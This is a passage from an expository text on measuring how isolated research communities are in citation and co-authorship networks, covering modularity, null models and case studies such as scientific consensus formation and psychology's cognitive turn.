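Here S is the number of nodes and k is the average number of links per node. For a very large network, the formula gives about 0.63 when papers average four links and about 0.22 when they average 20. Citation networks within a single field are often sparse, so their Q means little unless it is compared with that of a random network.

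*Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (Chen and Redner, 2009) made this comparison for 2,920 physics papers with more than 100 citations each. Q was 0.543 for the real network and between 0.18 and 0.25 for 20 randomly rewired copies, in which every paper kept its number of citations and references. The formula would have given about 0.38, so it can't replace running the same program on rewired copies. The physics clusters are clearly not due to chance, but they correspond to subjects such as quantum information and Bose-Einstein condensation, and a division of labour would produce them just as well as a breakdown in communication would.

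### Many divisions with nearly the same score

Even in a network with real clusters, the boundaries may be arbitrary. Chen and Redner's method put theoretical and experimental papers on the fractional quantum Hall effect in separate clusters, but merging the two would lower Q by only 0.0000136, and the citation link between them was the strongest between any two of the 61 largest clusters. The split is therefore weak evidence of fragmentation between theorists and experimenters. When Chen and Redner clustered the same papers with Louvain, it agreed with their original method on the placement of about 87 per cent of them.

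Fortunato's review, *Community detection in graphs* (2009), warns that modularity is extremely sensitive even to individual links, so a missing reference could move the boundary between clusters. It is safer to run the program many times, with some links removed at random, and rely only on the groups that stay together in nearly every run.

### Comparing methods on citation data

*Clustering Scientific Publications Based on Citation Relations* (Šubelj, van Eck and Waltman, 2015) compared 30 clustering methods, some of them variants of one another, on four direct citation networks from Web of Science. The networks ranged from about 2,000 papers in bibliometrics to 11 million papers in all fields. The table below gives results for five methods on 32,628 papers in library and information science. The last column shows how much two runs of the same method differed, on a scale from 0 (identical)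 to 1.

| Method | Number of clusters | Links inside clusters | Q | Difference between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louvain | 488 | 84.5% | 0.734 | 0.194 |
| BPA | 1,002 | 86.2% | 0.664 | 0.213 |
| Infomap | 1,871 | 61.5% | 0.602 | 0.133 |
| OSLOM | 1,914 | 45.9% | 0.453 | 0.364 |
| Graclus | 2,175 | 29.2% | 0.290 | 0.417 |

The share of links that fall inside clusters is the figure most relevant to studying isolation, but it ranges from 29 to 86 per cent for the same papers and citations, depending on the clustering method. With BPA, the field seems to consist of groups that mostly cite themselves, whereas with Graclus most citations go to other groups. Much of the difference comes from cluster size, since large clusters contain more links regardless of whom researchers tend to cite.

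Van Eck and Waltman then examined the clusters in their own subfield, bibliometrics. They preferred Infomap, which simulates a random walk along the links and looks for clusters in which the walk tends to stay for a long time. Louvain had the highest Q, as expected, since it maximises Q, but its clusters were too coarse. When they raised its resolution, some of the larger clusters still mixed topics, and the papers in them had little in common beyond a country or region. BPA put almost the whole bibliometric literature into one cluster of 3,808 papers. Graclus spread papers on the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, over four clusters. Van Eck and Waltman could see no reason for separating three of them, but an outsider might have taken those three for rival schools.

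Infomap had faults too. It put more than a quarter of the papers into clusters of fewer than 15 papers, and in clusters of fewer than 100, a significant share of the papers, sometimes about 25 per cent, were only weakly connected to the main topic. The preference for Infomap also rests on two people's judgement about one subfield. Šubelj and colleagues ran every method with its default settings, apart from a few variants, so some might have done better with tuning. They did not test co-citation or bibliographic coupling, and the Leiden algorithm did not yet exist.

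### Which topics the clusters recover

A clustering method may work well for one kind of topic and badly for another. Bascur, Verberne and colleagues (2024) tested this on 2.94 million biomedical papers from 2013 to 2017 in *Which topics are best represented by science maps?*. They used two sets of Leiden clusters, one based on citation links and the other on text similarity, each at three resolutions ranging from about 300 large clusters to more than 20,000 small ones. Their topics were 10,191 subject headings from the US National Library of Medicine, in 14 categories such as diseases, organisms and scientific disciplines.

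For each topic, Bascur and colleagues selected the clusters with the most papers on it until they had covered a quarter, half or three-quarters of the topic's papers. They then calculated the share of all papers in those clusters that were on the topic. They ranked the categories 45 times, once for each combination of three resolutions, three levels of coverage and five ranges of topic size. On the citation maps, diseases came first and geographical topics last in all 45 rankings. Scientific disciplines, health care and information science were also near the bottom on both the citation maps and the text maps.

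The low rank of scientific disciplines matters most for studies of fragmentation. Bascur and colleagues conclude that the way scientists cite one another is only weakly related to the way they define their fields. They mention Matthias Held and Theresa Velden's study of invasion biology, the field that investigates species that spread outside their native range. On a citation map, papers from this field were grouped into clusters about particular organisms. A paper on an invasive crab, for example, might be placed with other papers on crabs. The map would make invasion biology look scattered even if its researchers read one another closely, because the program had to put each paper in one cluster and the paper's citations were tied more strongly to the organism than to the field.

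## Measuring how isolated the clusters are

A clustering program divides a network into groups but doesn't show how isolated they are. To find out, an analyst measures the links within and between the groups and compares the result with what would be expected by chance. An analyst can also form the groups by labeling papers by keyword, journal or discipline. This would keep the invasion biologists together, even though a citation map splits them up by the organisms they study.

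### Counting links inside and between groups

The simplest measure is the in-group share, the fraction of links that join members of the same group. It runs from 0, when every link is between groups, to 1, when none is. In the co-citation network of the older papers A to D, the link weights are 2 for A-B, 1 for A-C, 1 for B-C and 2 for C-D. If the groups are {A, B} and {C, D}, 4 of the 6 units of weight are within groups, so the in-group share is 0.67.

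The E-I index, which David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced in 1988, subtracts internal links from external ones. The textbook *Introduction to social network methods* defines it as

E-I = (external links − internal links)/all links

The index runs from −1, when all links are internal, to +1, when all are external, and does not depend on the direction of links. In the example it is (2 − 4)/6, or −1/3. It always equals 1 minus twice the in-group share, so reporting both adds no information.

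Both measures can also be calculated for a single group. The links inside {A, B} have a total weight of 2, and the links leading out of it also total 2, so its in-group share is 0.5. The share for {C, D} is also 0.5. Both are below the overall 0.67 because a link between the groups counts once in the overall total but counts against each group separately. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking which kind of share each one reports.

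Conductance measures how easily a random walk leaves a group. It is the weight of the links leaving the group, divided by the sum of its members' link weights or the sum of non-members' link weights, whichever is smaller. {A, B} has a conductance of 2/6, or 0.33, so a walker who starts inside the group and follows links in proportion to their weight would leave on about one step in three. A conductance near 0 means the group is nearly closed, and a conductance of 1 means all its links lead out.

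### Why a raw in-group share misleads

If the same four papers are instead divided unevenly, into {A, B, C} and {D}, the links A-B, A-C and B-C are internal and have a total weight of 4. The in-group share is again 0.67 and the E-I index is again −1/3, but all of D's links go to the other group. The overall share is high only because the larger group contains most of the link weight.

The correction compares the in-group share with the share expected by chance, which is the second term of the modularity formula, (d_c/2m)², summed over the groups. The expected share is 0.50 for the even split and (10/12)² + (2/12)² = 0.72 for the uneven one. The observed share of 0.67 is above chance for the even split and below it for the uneven one, so only the even split shows any separation.

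Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed several measures of how strongly like nodes link to like. For groups, the standard one is the assortativity coefficient, which *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) describes as modularity divided by its highest possible value:

r = (in-group share − expected share)/(1 − expected share)

The coefficient r is 1 when no link crosses between groups and 0 when the in-group share of links equals what chance predicts. It is 0.33 for the even split and −0.20 for the uneven split.

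Conductance does distinguish the two splits, since D on its own has a conductance of 1. But it also needs to be compared with a chance value. With random linking, a group's conductance would be about 1 minus its fraction of all link ends, or 0.5 for a school that makes up half the field and 0.98 for one that makes up a fiftieth. A tiny school with a conductance of 0.7 therefore sends most of its citations outside but is still far more inward-looking than expected by chance.

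Unequal groups have the opposite effect on the overall share. If one group has 90 per cent of the link ends and the other has 10 per cent, random linking gives an in-group share of 0.82 and an E-I index of −0.64, which could be mistaken for a deep division. *How Many Tweets Do We Need?* (2022), a study of polarised topics on Japanese Twitter, uses an adaptive E-I index that replaces link counts with densities, the number of links divided by the number of pairs that could be linked. Random linking gives the same density within and between groups. The adaptive index corrects for group size but not for how many links each member has.

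The E-I index seems much less sensitive to group size in Salloum, Chen and Kivelä's *Separating Polarization from Noise* (2021). They generated divided networks of 10,000 nodes, with between 10 and 50 per cent of the nodes in the smaller group, and both versions of the index changed by only a few percentage points. But links between the groups were rare by design, so the index was close to −1 whatever the group sizes. In a field with moderate contact between groups, size would matter more.

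In a worked example from the textbook, organisations of three types exchange information through 14 links within a type and 50 between types, which gives an E-I index of +0.563. With these group sizes and this number of links, the index cannot fall below +0.25, and placing the links at random gives +0.467 on average. The organisations therefore had slightly more outside contact than chance predicts, but a difference of this size is common in random trials (p = 0.203). The textbook reports a mild tendency towards closure because it rescales the index to run from −1 to +1 over the possible range and gets −0.167. On that scale the chance value is about −0.42, so the observed value is still above chance.

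### Components, paths and bridges

In-group share and conductance depend only on direct links, while other measures use chains of links. A small co-authorship network shows the difference between the two kinds. Ten researchers in Porto have all written papers with one another, and so have ten in Leeds. In one version, a single joint paper links one person in Porto to one in Leeds. In the other, each person in Porto has written a paper with a different person in Leeds, making ten links between the cities.

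| Measure | One link | Ten links |
|---|---|---|
| In-group share | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| E-I index | −0.98 | −0.80 |
| Conductance of each group | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Researchers in the giant component | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average path between the groups | 2.8 steps | 1.9 steps |
| Between-group pairs within two steps | 19% | 100% |
| Between-group paths through the two busiest authors | 99% | 9% |

Analysts usually report the giant component's share of all nodes. A low share means that many researchers have no path to that component, unless their links are missing from the database. A high share is weak evidence of contact, and here it is 100 per cent in both versions. Some analysts, including Salloum and colleagues, delete everything outside the giant component before they measure anything else, which removes the most isolated researchers.

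The path length between two people is the number of links in the shortest chain joining them. To measure separation, an analyst compares the average path length between people in different groups with the average between people in the same group, which is 1 step here. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, also use a weighted version in which a link's length is 1 divided by the number of papers the two people share, so a link between two people with nine joint papers is a ninth of a step long.

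Average path length leaves out pairs with no path between them, so a network can look more connected after it breaks up. With one link between Porto and Leeds, the average over all pairs in the network is 1.95 steps. Without it, the average over the pairs that are still connected falls to 1.

The share of pairs reachable within k steps avoids this problem because pairs without a path still count in the total. The share depends on k, so it is best to report it for several values of k. For example, 19 per cent of the pairs between Porto and Leeds are reachable within two steps in the one-link version and 100 per cent in the ten-link version, but within three steps the figure is 100 per cent in both.

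Bridge concentration measures how much the contact between two groups depends on a few people. The analyst finds the shortest paths between all pairs with one member in each group and calculates the share that run through a small set of authors, such as the 1 per cent with the most co-authors. In the table, a path doesn't count as running through its own end points, and two equally short paths count half each. With one link, almost every path runs through the same two people, and the groups would lose all contact if either left. With ten links, no two people carry more than 9 per cent of the paths.

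To test how fragile the contact between clusters is, an analyst can remove the most connected authors and measure again. The analyst must then choose a new top 1 per cent from the authors who remain. If the analyst keeps counting paths through the removed authors, the concentration falls to zero by definition.

### Shuffling the labels

The formula for the expected in-group share works only for that one measure. For the others, analysts create many randomised copies of the data and calculate the measure on each. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) traces this practice back to at least 1938, when Jacob Moreno and his colleague Jennings compared a real network with seven that they had randomised by hand. They had built the real network by asking 26 children at a girls' school in New York State to name three preferred dining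 partners.

One common null model leaves the network alone and shuffles the group labels:

1. Keep every node and every link.
2. Take all the group labels and deal them out again at random, so that each group keeps its size.
3. Calculate the measure with the new labels.
4. Repeat this about a thousand times and count how often a shuffled value is at least as extreme as the real one.

Four papers are few enough to check every case. There are three ways to divide A to D into two pairs, with in-group weights of 4, 1 and 1, so the average in-group share is 0.33. There are four ways to set one paper apart, with an in-group weight of 4 if that paper is D, 3 if it is A or B, and 2 if it is C, so the average share is 0.50. The observed share of 0.67 is above the shuffled average for both splits, even though the formula put the uneven split below chance.

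The two methods disagree because D has the fewest links of the four papers. When the shuffle sets C apart instead, twice as much weight crosses between the groups. *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis* (2020) explains that shuffling attributes preserves the network's structure and breaks any correlation between that structure and the attributes. One such correlation is between a node's group and its number of links. A result above the shuffled values therefore shows that the labels are correlated with the network's structure, but perhaps only because one group publishes or cites less than the other.

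Shuffling is also of little use when the groups came from a clustering program. The program has already searched for a division with many internal links, so a random division will nearly always have fewer.

### Rewiring the links

The other common null model keeps the labels in place and rewires the links, while each node keeps its number of links:

1. Pick two links at random, such as A-B and C-D.
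2. Exchange their ends, so that they become A-C and B-D, or A-D and B-C.
3. If this would create a link that cannot exist, such as one from a paper to itself, leave the network as it was.
4. Go on until the exchanges have erased the original pattern, then calculate the measure.
5. Repeat to build up a range of chance values.

This null model tests whether the members of a group link to one another more than expected from the number of links each member has. Unlike label shuffling, it corrects for productive authors and heavily cited papers.

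A weighted network can be rewired one link at a time if its weights are counts, as they are in the example, where A-B can be treated as two separate links. Fosdick and colleagues warn that this doesn't work for weights that are not counts, which would include cosines. They say that randomising such a network while keeping each node's number of links and total weight the same is an open problem.

The analyst also has to decide which links are possible. The formula for the expected share allows a paper to link to itself, but a paper can't be co-cited with itself. Without self-links, only six networks give A to D the same totals as before. For the even split, the in-group share averages 0.22 over those six, well below the observed 0.67. (The average is 0.30 if each network is weighted by the number of ways to pair up its link ends.) For the uneven split, the share is 0.67 in all six because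 both of D's links have to leave its group, so that split could not have shown separation with these totals.

These choices often matter less in large networks, but not always. Fosdick and colleagues tested whether well-connected authors write with other well-connected authors in a network of 9,072 computational geometers. The correlation expected by chance could be positive or negative, depending on which links the null model allowed and how it counted repeated ones.

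Rewiring also causes a problem in co-authorship networks, because a paper with ten authors creates 45 links at once and rewiring breaks them up as if they were independent. The rewired network may look nothing like one that real papers could produce, in which case the real network will seem unusually clustered. A more suitable null model would move authors between papers while preserving the number of papers per author and authors per paper. Fosdick and colleagues describe ecologists who did the equivalent with bird species and islands.

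If the groups came from a clustering program, the analyst should run the program again on every rewired copy, as Salloum and colleagues do. Otherwise the analyst compares groups fitted to the real network with the same groups on a network they were not fitted to. Labels from outside the network, such as those based on keywords, should stay fixed. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, criticise this kind of correction partly because it is unclear whether the labels belong to the data or to the measure.

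Using both null models shows where a result comes from. Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. The figure was 38.3 per cent after rewiring and 52.9 per cent after shuffling the labels. Unequal numbers of co-authors alone would therefore produce much of the concentration. Most of the rest remains when the labels are random, so it comes from other features of the co-authorship network. Only about five percentage points depend on who works on safety and who works on ethics.

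### Effect size and significance

Raw scores can rank networks in the wrong order. Salloum and colleagues studied eight scores of political division, including modularity and the E-I index, and found that all of them could be high for random networks, especially sparse ones. One of the eight, Random Walk Controversy, measures whether random walks reach well-connected members of the group they started in more often than those of the other group. A Twitter network about a British election debate scored 0.57, while randomly rewired copies of it averaged 0.27. A Twitter network about a Finnish hashtag scored higher, at 0.68, but its rewired copies averaged 0.74, so it was less divided than they were.

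Salloum and colleagues correct a score in two ways. One is to subtract the average of the rewired copies, which gives an effect size:

effect size = observed score − average score of the rewired copies

The other is to divide this difference by the standard deviation of the copies' scores, which gives a z-score. Both methods were tested on 203 Twitter networks that people had labelled as polarised or not. Subtracting the average improved every score's ability to tell the two kinds apart by 38 to 220 per cent, measured on a scale from 0 (random guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction). The z-scores gave similar results. The labels are imperfect because a researcher assigned most of them after reading a sample of tweets.

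Preti and colleagues object that different null models give different baselines, so a corrected score depends on an arbitrary choice. They prefer to remove the cause of the bias. Random Walk Controversy is too high on random networks because some walks start from the well-connected people they are meant to reach, and these walks count as staying in their own group. Their own score, DSP, treats every node as a possible starting point and has an expected value of zero when links and labels are random. But this builds one particular null model into the score, so an analyst who wants to allow for heavily cited papers still has to compare the score with those of rewired copies of the network.

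The difference between effect size and significance matters most in large networks. Suppose two equal groups have an expected in-group share of 0.50 and an observed share of 0.51, an excess of one link in a hundred. If the links are independent, the standard deviation of the share is about 0.05 in a network of 100 links and 0.0005 in a network of one million. The observed share is then 0.2 standard deviations above chance in the small network and 20 in the large one, although the effect size is the same.

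A tiny p-value in a network of a million citations therefore gives almost no information about how isolated the groups are. In a small network, even a large effect may not be significant. The even split of A to D has twice the in-group share that label shuffling gives on average, but one in three of the possible divisions gives a share at least that high, so the result could never reach significance. Z-scores also grow with the number of links, so they are a poor way to compare a small field with a large one. A study should report the observed value, the average of the null model and the difference between them, and use the p-value only to rule out chance.

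### When one group ignores the other

The in-group share doesn't show whether citation between groups is one-sided. Suppose two schools, North and South, each make 100 citations. North gives 70 to its own papers and 30 to South's, while South gives all 100 to its own. The in-group share is 170 out of 200, or 0.85. It would also be 0.85 if each school gave 15 citations to the other.

*Collaboration in sensor network research* (2009) describes a version of the assortativity coefficient for directed links. The expected in-group share is each group's fraction of the citations given multiplied by its fraction of the citations received, summed over the groups. North and South each give 50 per cent of the citations, but North receives 35 per cent and South receives 65 per cent. The expected share is therefore 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65, or 0.50, which makes r equal to 0.70. It is also 0.70 in the balanced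 case, so this coefficient doesn't reveal the asymmetry either.

Reporting each direction separately solves this problem. *The structure and function of complex networks* describes the measure for each direction as a conditional probability, the chance that a link from a node of one type leads to a node of another. Here it is 0.30 from North to South and 0 from South to North. By chance, we would expect 65 citations from North to South and 35 from South to North, so each school cites the other less than expected, and South never cites North.

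Before attributing a lack of citations to North to South's citing habits, one should check when the papers appeared. South's papers could not have cited North's if they all came out earlier. Ordinary rewiring does not account for publication dates. If a 2018 paper cites one from 2017 and a 2012 paper cites one from 2005, exchanging the two references makes the 2012 paper cite work that did not yet exist. Fosdick and colleagues recommend a null model for citations that accounts for publication dates. One simple way to do this is to exchange references only between papers from the same year, so that the gap in years between each cited paper and the paper citing it stays the same.

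## What citation maps have found in established fields

### Two camps in information science

In *Visualizing a Discipline* (1998), Howard White and Katherine McCain mapped information science, the discipline that includes bibliometrics. They took the 120 authors cited most often in 12 leading journals from 1972 to 1995 and counted how many papers cited each pair together. They used factor analysis to group authors with similar co-citation records, allowing one author to belong to several groups, and drew maps that placed frequently co-cited authors close together.

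The authors fell into two groups. One worked on retrieval, the study of how computers and library users find documents. The other studied literatures themselves, for instance by counting citations or tracing how scientists communicate. Few authors were between the two groups, and White and McCain judged the discipline to be only weakly integrated.

A gap like this is stronger evidence of separation on a map of authors than on a map of papers, because anyone with well-known work in both camps would have brought them closer together. But people who work between two specialties may not be among the 120 most cited authors, and a larger sample might have included more of them. The gap may also reflect a division of labour, since someone who designs search software may not need a theory of citation.

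### Modularity as a sign of consensus

Drawing the same network for successive periods can show whether camps are coming together. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, did this for a series of scientific claims to find out when researchers had begun to treat each one as a fact. They drew on sociologist Bruno Latour's idea of a black box, a claim that scientists rely on without reopening the question. They argued that divisions within a literature matter less to its overall structure as consensus forms.

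The fullest account of the procedure available comes from adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, who later applied it to another dispute:

1. Search a database for papers on the claim. For the claim that ultraviolet radiation causes cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined words for sunlight and tanning with words for cancer.
2. Take the papers from a window of several years and link them by direct citation. The width of the window is the median age of the works that papers were citing at the time.
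3. Divide the network into clusters and calculate its modularity, Q.
4. Divide Q by the logarithm of the number of papers, because Q depends on the size of the network.
5. Move the window forward and repeat.

Shwed and Bearman read a high score as a sign of rival camps, a falling score as a sign that consensus is forming, and a score that stays low as a sign that researchers have reached it.

There were six settled cases, according to a project report on the grant database Grantome. They included the claims that smoking causes cancer, that coffee does not, and that human activity is changing the climate. Shwed and Bearman then applied the method to two questions they classed as still contested, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

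*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012) describes three patterns and illustrates each with one case. Climate research followed a spiral, in which researchers quickly settle one question and use the answer to raise new ones. The fragmentation score falls and stays low because new papers keep citing a common core. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, in which researchers kept returning to old questions. Research on vaccines and autism had a flat pattern, which Shwed and Bearman attribute to scientists responding to irrelevant criticism from outside science. So the method did not class a public controversy as a scientific one merely because it produced many papers.

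Shwed and Bearman also compared the scores with the dates of official statements. According to adams and Light, the score for ultraviolet radiation had dropped sharply by 1997, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer reported on its dangers. The score for climate change had dropped by the time of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 report and had settled long before the panel's 2007 report. But the score for smoking had not yet settled when the US Surgeon General's first report on it came out. Official statements can come before, during or after a score's fall, so their dates are only a loose check on the method.

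In the smoking case, the score was unexpectedly high in the 1970s, which the Grantome report traces to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette. Shwed interviewed some of them to check the finding. The report calls this scientific contestation, but the high score may have come from a new specialty rather than renewed doubt about the claim. Designing a safer cigarette makes most sense for people who accept that ordinary cigarettes are dangerous.

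### The effect of growth on the score

The adjustment for size seems too strong. Some correction makes sense because Q tends to rise with size by chance, but dividing by the logarithm of the number of papers halves the score when a literature grows from 100 papers to 10,000 and Q stays the same. According to the formula of Guimerà and colleagues, the highest Q in a random network with four links per node is about 0.50 for 100 nodes and 0.62 for 10,000. Dividing by the natural logarithm turns these values into 0.11 and 0.07. The adjusted score would therefore fall by more than a third as the network grew, even though it had no camps at either size.

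Longer reference lists would also lower the score, because the Q expected by chance falls as papers have more links. An analyst can separate both effects from a real change by comparing the network in each window with rewired copies of it.

In 2013, when the US Supreme Court heard two cases on same-sex marriage, Justice Antonin Scalia suggested that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children with same-sex parents fare. To test this, adams and Light collected 19,430 publications and tracked the score over time windows ending between 1977 and 2013. The score was high until the mid-1980s, dropped sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, which they interpret as a spiral towards consensus.

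Their search had also picked up much irrelevant work, such as studies of same-sex twins. As a check, they started from the works cited in three briefs to the court and one statement in the journal *Pediatrics*, then followed citations outwards for one, two and three steps. This gave networks of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 publications. The score fell in all three, but later in the networks closest to the starting set.

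Adams and Light interpret the similar curves as evidence that the irrelevant papers did little harm. But the full corpus is more than six times as large as the largest of these networks, and much of it may have little to do with the question. If the score falls whether or not the papers are relevant, the cause could be something all four networks share, such as growth. The study does not compare them with rewired networks, which could rule this out.

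Reading the papers gives better evidence than the score, which, as adams and Light point out, cannot show what researchers agree on. They read the most cited tenth of the papers from four time windows. Papers in the window ending in 1985 had mixed results. By 1990, researchers were comparing lesbian mothers with other single mothers, to separate the effect of a parent's sexuality from the effect of a break-up, and had begun to find no difference. In the windows ending in 2000 and 2010, the papers overwhelmingly found no disadvantage. Reading only the most cited papers could miss a minority view, but it does show what the best-known work concluded.

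### What a missing citation means

In *Detecting Communities through Network Data*, Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) criticized Shwed and Bearman's method for assuming that every citation is a positive link and that a lack of citations means disagreement. Authors sometimes cite a paper to criticize it, and they may leave one out simply because it is about something else.

Hostile citations could make a divided field look united. Suppose two camps each make 100 citations, 60 to their own papers and 40 attacking the other camp's. If every citation counts equally, the in-group share is 0.60 and Q is only 0.10, which could pass for near-consensus. Without the hostile citations, the in-group share is 1 and Q is 0.50, the highest value two equal clusters can reach. Something similar happened on a small scale in the research on same-sex parents. Mark Regnerus disputed the consensus in a 2012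 article. Several supporters of the consensus cited it solely to debunk it, according to adams and Light, and each of those citations linked a dissenter to the mainstream.

Bruggeman and colleagues extended modularity to include negative links. They report that a small proportion of negative links, as is common in science, was enough to change the clusters significantly. They also found that when positive and negative citations were not distinguished, the clusters were specialised subfields rather than opposing camps.

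Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of clusters in the procedure. They also objected that deciding which citations are negative requires expert judgement, and they had designed their method to measure contestation without relying on experts who might be partisan.

Shwed and Bearman have the better case on negative citations as long as such citations are rare. In *A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology*, Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues (2023) mention a study of immunology in which only 2.4 per cent of citations were negative. Imagine two equal clusters with 1,000 citations in total, of which 40 cross between the clusters and 24 of those are negative. Removing the 24 raises Q only from 0.46 to 0.48. A few negative citations could still move individual papers from one cluster to another, as Bruggeman and colleagues found, but Shwed and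 Bearman rely on the overall score, not on which papers belong to which cluster. The objection has more force for a literature built around a dispute, where negative citations may be much more common than in immunology.

The point about missing citations still holds, because the physics clusters that Chen and Redner found corresponded to subjects, and the work on safer cigarettes seems to be another example. If the clusters are subfields, a high score doesn't prove that there is a dispute. Shwed and Bearman can answer that their method never required clusters to be rival camps, but then they need another reason to interpret a high score as contestation.

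Their defence of a method without experts is only partly convincing. The analyst still has to choose the search terms, and Adams and Light had to read the papers to find out what the consensus was. Classifying citations by hand also need not be partisan, since several people can do it independently and report how often they agree. A fall in modularity that exceeds the effect of growth is good evidence that papers increasingly draw on the same works, but weaker evidence that their authors agree.

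### The cognitive turn in psychology

Historians have argued for decades about whether psychology went through a revolution. On the standard account, behaviourists dominated American experimental psychology in the first half of the twentieth century and explained what people and animals do without reference to mental processes. Cognitive psychologists, who studied processes such as memory and attention, replaced them in the 1960s and 1970s. Other historians describe a slow evolution, or call the revolution a myth that cognitive psychologists invented to give themselves a shared identity.

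Engelen and colleagues tested the standard account on 332,498 articles from 529 English-language psychology journals, published from 1946 to 1990. They split the articles into nine five-year periods and drew four author co-citation maps for each, with about 200, 800, 3,200 and 12,800 authors. They varied the size because a small map might miss much of the field and a large one might contain chance links between little-cited people. They weighted each link by its association strength, the number of times papers cited two authors together divided by the number expected by chance. They discarded five of the 36 maps because some authors in them had fewer than five citations.

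For each map, they calculated the share of all citations that went to authors in the behaviourist and cognitive clusters. The table gives the range across maps of different sizes.

| Period | Behaviourist clusters | Cognitive clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1946–50 | 14–21% | none |
| 1951–55 | 18–31% | none |
| 1956–60 | 15–37% | none |
| 1961–65 | 20–38% | 13–18% |
| 1966–70 | 20–23% | 13–28% |
| 1971–75 | 19–25% | 16–26% |
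| 1976–80 | 11–21% | 21–26% |
| 1981–85 | 7–11% | 21–29% |
| 1986–90 | 5–9% | 23–33% |

The results support part of the standard account. Cognitive psychology separated from behaviourism in the early 1960s and became one of the largest clusters within a decade. The 25 most cited cognitive psychologists in 1966–70 were also younger, with a median age of 43, compared with 51 or 52 for the most cited behaviourists and for the most cited authors in the rest of the field.

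But the largest group in psychology as a whole after the war was researchers on intelligence and personality, not behaviourists. In 1946–50 this group received 35 per cent of the citations on the smallest map. Cognitive psychologists did not immediately displace the behaviourists, whose share held steady for about ten years after the split. The groups that lost ground in that period were the mental testers and the psychoanalysts, whose share fell from 15–17 per cent in 1961–65 to 5–6 per cent in 1971–75. Behaviourism declined sharply only later, and fastest among the most cited authors. Engelen and colleagues suggest that many psychologists trained as behaviourists carried on with the same kind of work after the leading authors had moved on.

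Two of the results would have misled anyone who looked at only one map. The smallest map for 1986–90, which covers the 200 most cited authors, has no behaviourist cluster and puts the few remaining behaviourists, including B. F. Skinner, in the cognitive cluster. This is because there were too few of them to form their own cluster, not because they had become cognitive psychologists. The larger maps still show a behaviourist cluster.

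The other case concerns the date of the split. The ordinary maps for 1956–60 contain no cognitive cluster, but they count citations from all psychologists, including many who would have seen little difference between experimenters. Engelen and colleagues drew another map using only articles by authors in the behaviourist cluster. On that map, Jerome Bruner, George Miller and Noam Chomsky, who became leading figures in the cognitive turn, were already in a different cluster from Skinner. A map can therefore miss a division that matters to specialists when outsiders supply most of the co-citations.

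Cognitive psychologists often describe their work as interdisciplinary, yet in 1986–90 only 8 to 10 per cent of the journal citations in their articles were to journals outside psychology, compared with 15 to 19 per cent for behaviourists. Engelen and colleagues think behaviourism's decline may explain the difference, since the general psychology journals were turning to cognitive work and behaviourists had to publish and read elsewhere. If so, a group can have many links to other disciplines because journals in its own field publish less of its work. Part of the gap may also come from classifying old journals by their present-day subject labels.

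Engelen and colleagues counted only the first author of each cited work, and their data included no reference lists from books. Co-citation also lags behind events, so the dates are approximate. The main limit for a study of fragmentation is that the table shows how large the two schools were, not how much they read each other. Engelen and colleagues expect that the schools overlapped very little after the late 1960s, because few authors moved between the two clusters from one map to another. One exception was William Estes, who had used both approaches at different stages of his career. But two schools can each have a stable membership and still cite each other often, and only a count of the direct citations between them would show this.

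### Shared references across the sciences

Other researchers have used citations to compare consensus across whole disciplines. *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* recounts how earlier attempts with other kinds of data produced conflicting results. The sociologist Stephen Cole found no evidence that the "hard" sciences had more consensus than the "soft" ones. Lowell Hargens claimed that fields whose journals reject more papers have less consensus, but Cole and two colleagues argued that other variables explained the difference in rejection rates.

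Daniele Fanelli and Wolfgang Glänzel, in *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (2013), sampled nearly 29,000 papers from 12 disciplines. One of their measures used bibliographic coupling, because they reasoned that researchers who agree on theories and methods can build on the same earlier work. They combined this with other features that they expected to vary with consensus, such as paper length and the age of cited works. Authors who can take more for granted, for example, need fewer pages to explain their starting point.

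The physical sciences were at one end of the range and the social sciences at the other. The biological sciences were in between on most measures, and molecular biology was closer to physics than ecology or zoology was. Fanelli and Glänzel conclude that consensus declines gradually as the subject matter becomes more complex, with no sharp line between natural and social science.

Shared references alone would be weak evidence for this ranking of disciplines by consensus, because they also depend on how many topics a discipline covers. Suppose that the members of two disciplines agree about everything, and that papers share references only with other papers on the same topic. If one discipline has two equally large topics and the other has ten, about half of all pairs of papers will share references in the first but only a tenth in the second. This would look like a difference in consensus,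 although there is none. The other measures make the ranking more credible, since having more topics would not obviously make papers longer or their references older. The ranking still describes averages for whole disciplines, and it cannot show whether a particular field contains schools that ignore each other, because rival schools may well cite the same classics.

### Clusters with many links between them

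Statistics has clear clusters but also many citations between them. For *StatCite*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 189,101 papers published from 1981 to 2025 in 62 journals in statistics, econometrics and data mining. They found 1,022,238 direct citations among 157,277 of the papers. Before clustering, they reduced the network to a core of 25,324 papers and 354,450 citations, in which every paper has at least 13 links to other papers in the core. Their clustering method, D-SCORE, accounts for the direction of citations and for large differences in how often papers are cited. They tried several numbers of clusters and kept nine, which gave the highest modularity (Q = 0.433).

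The formula for random networks gives a Q of only about 0.17 for a network of this size and density, so searching many possible divisions does not explain these clusters. The clusters also correspond to recognisable subjects. The largest, with 8,224 papers, covers statistics with very many variables and how to choose among them, and one of the smaller ones covers studies that follow the same people over time.

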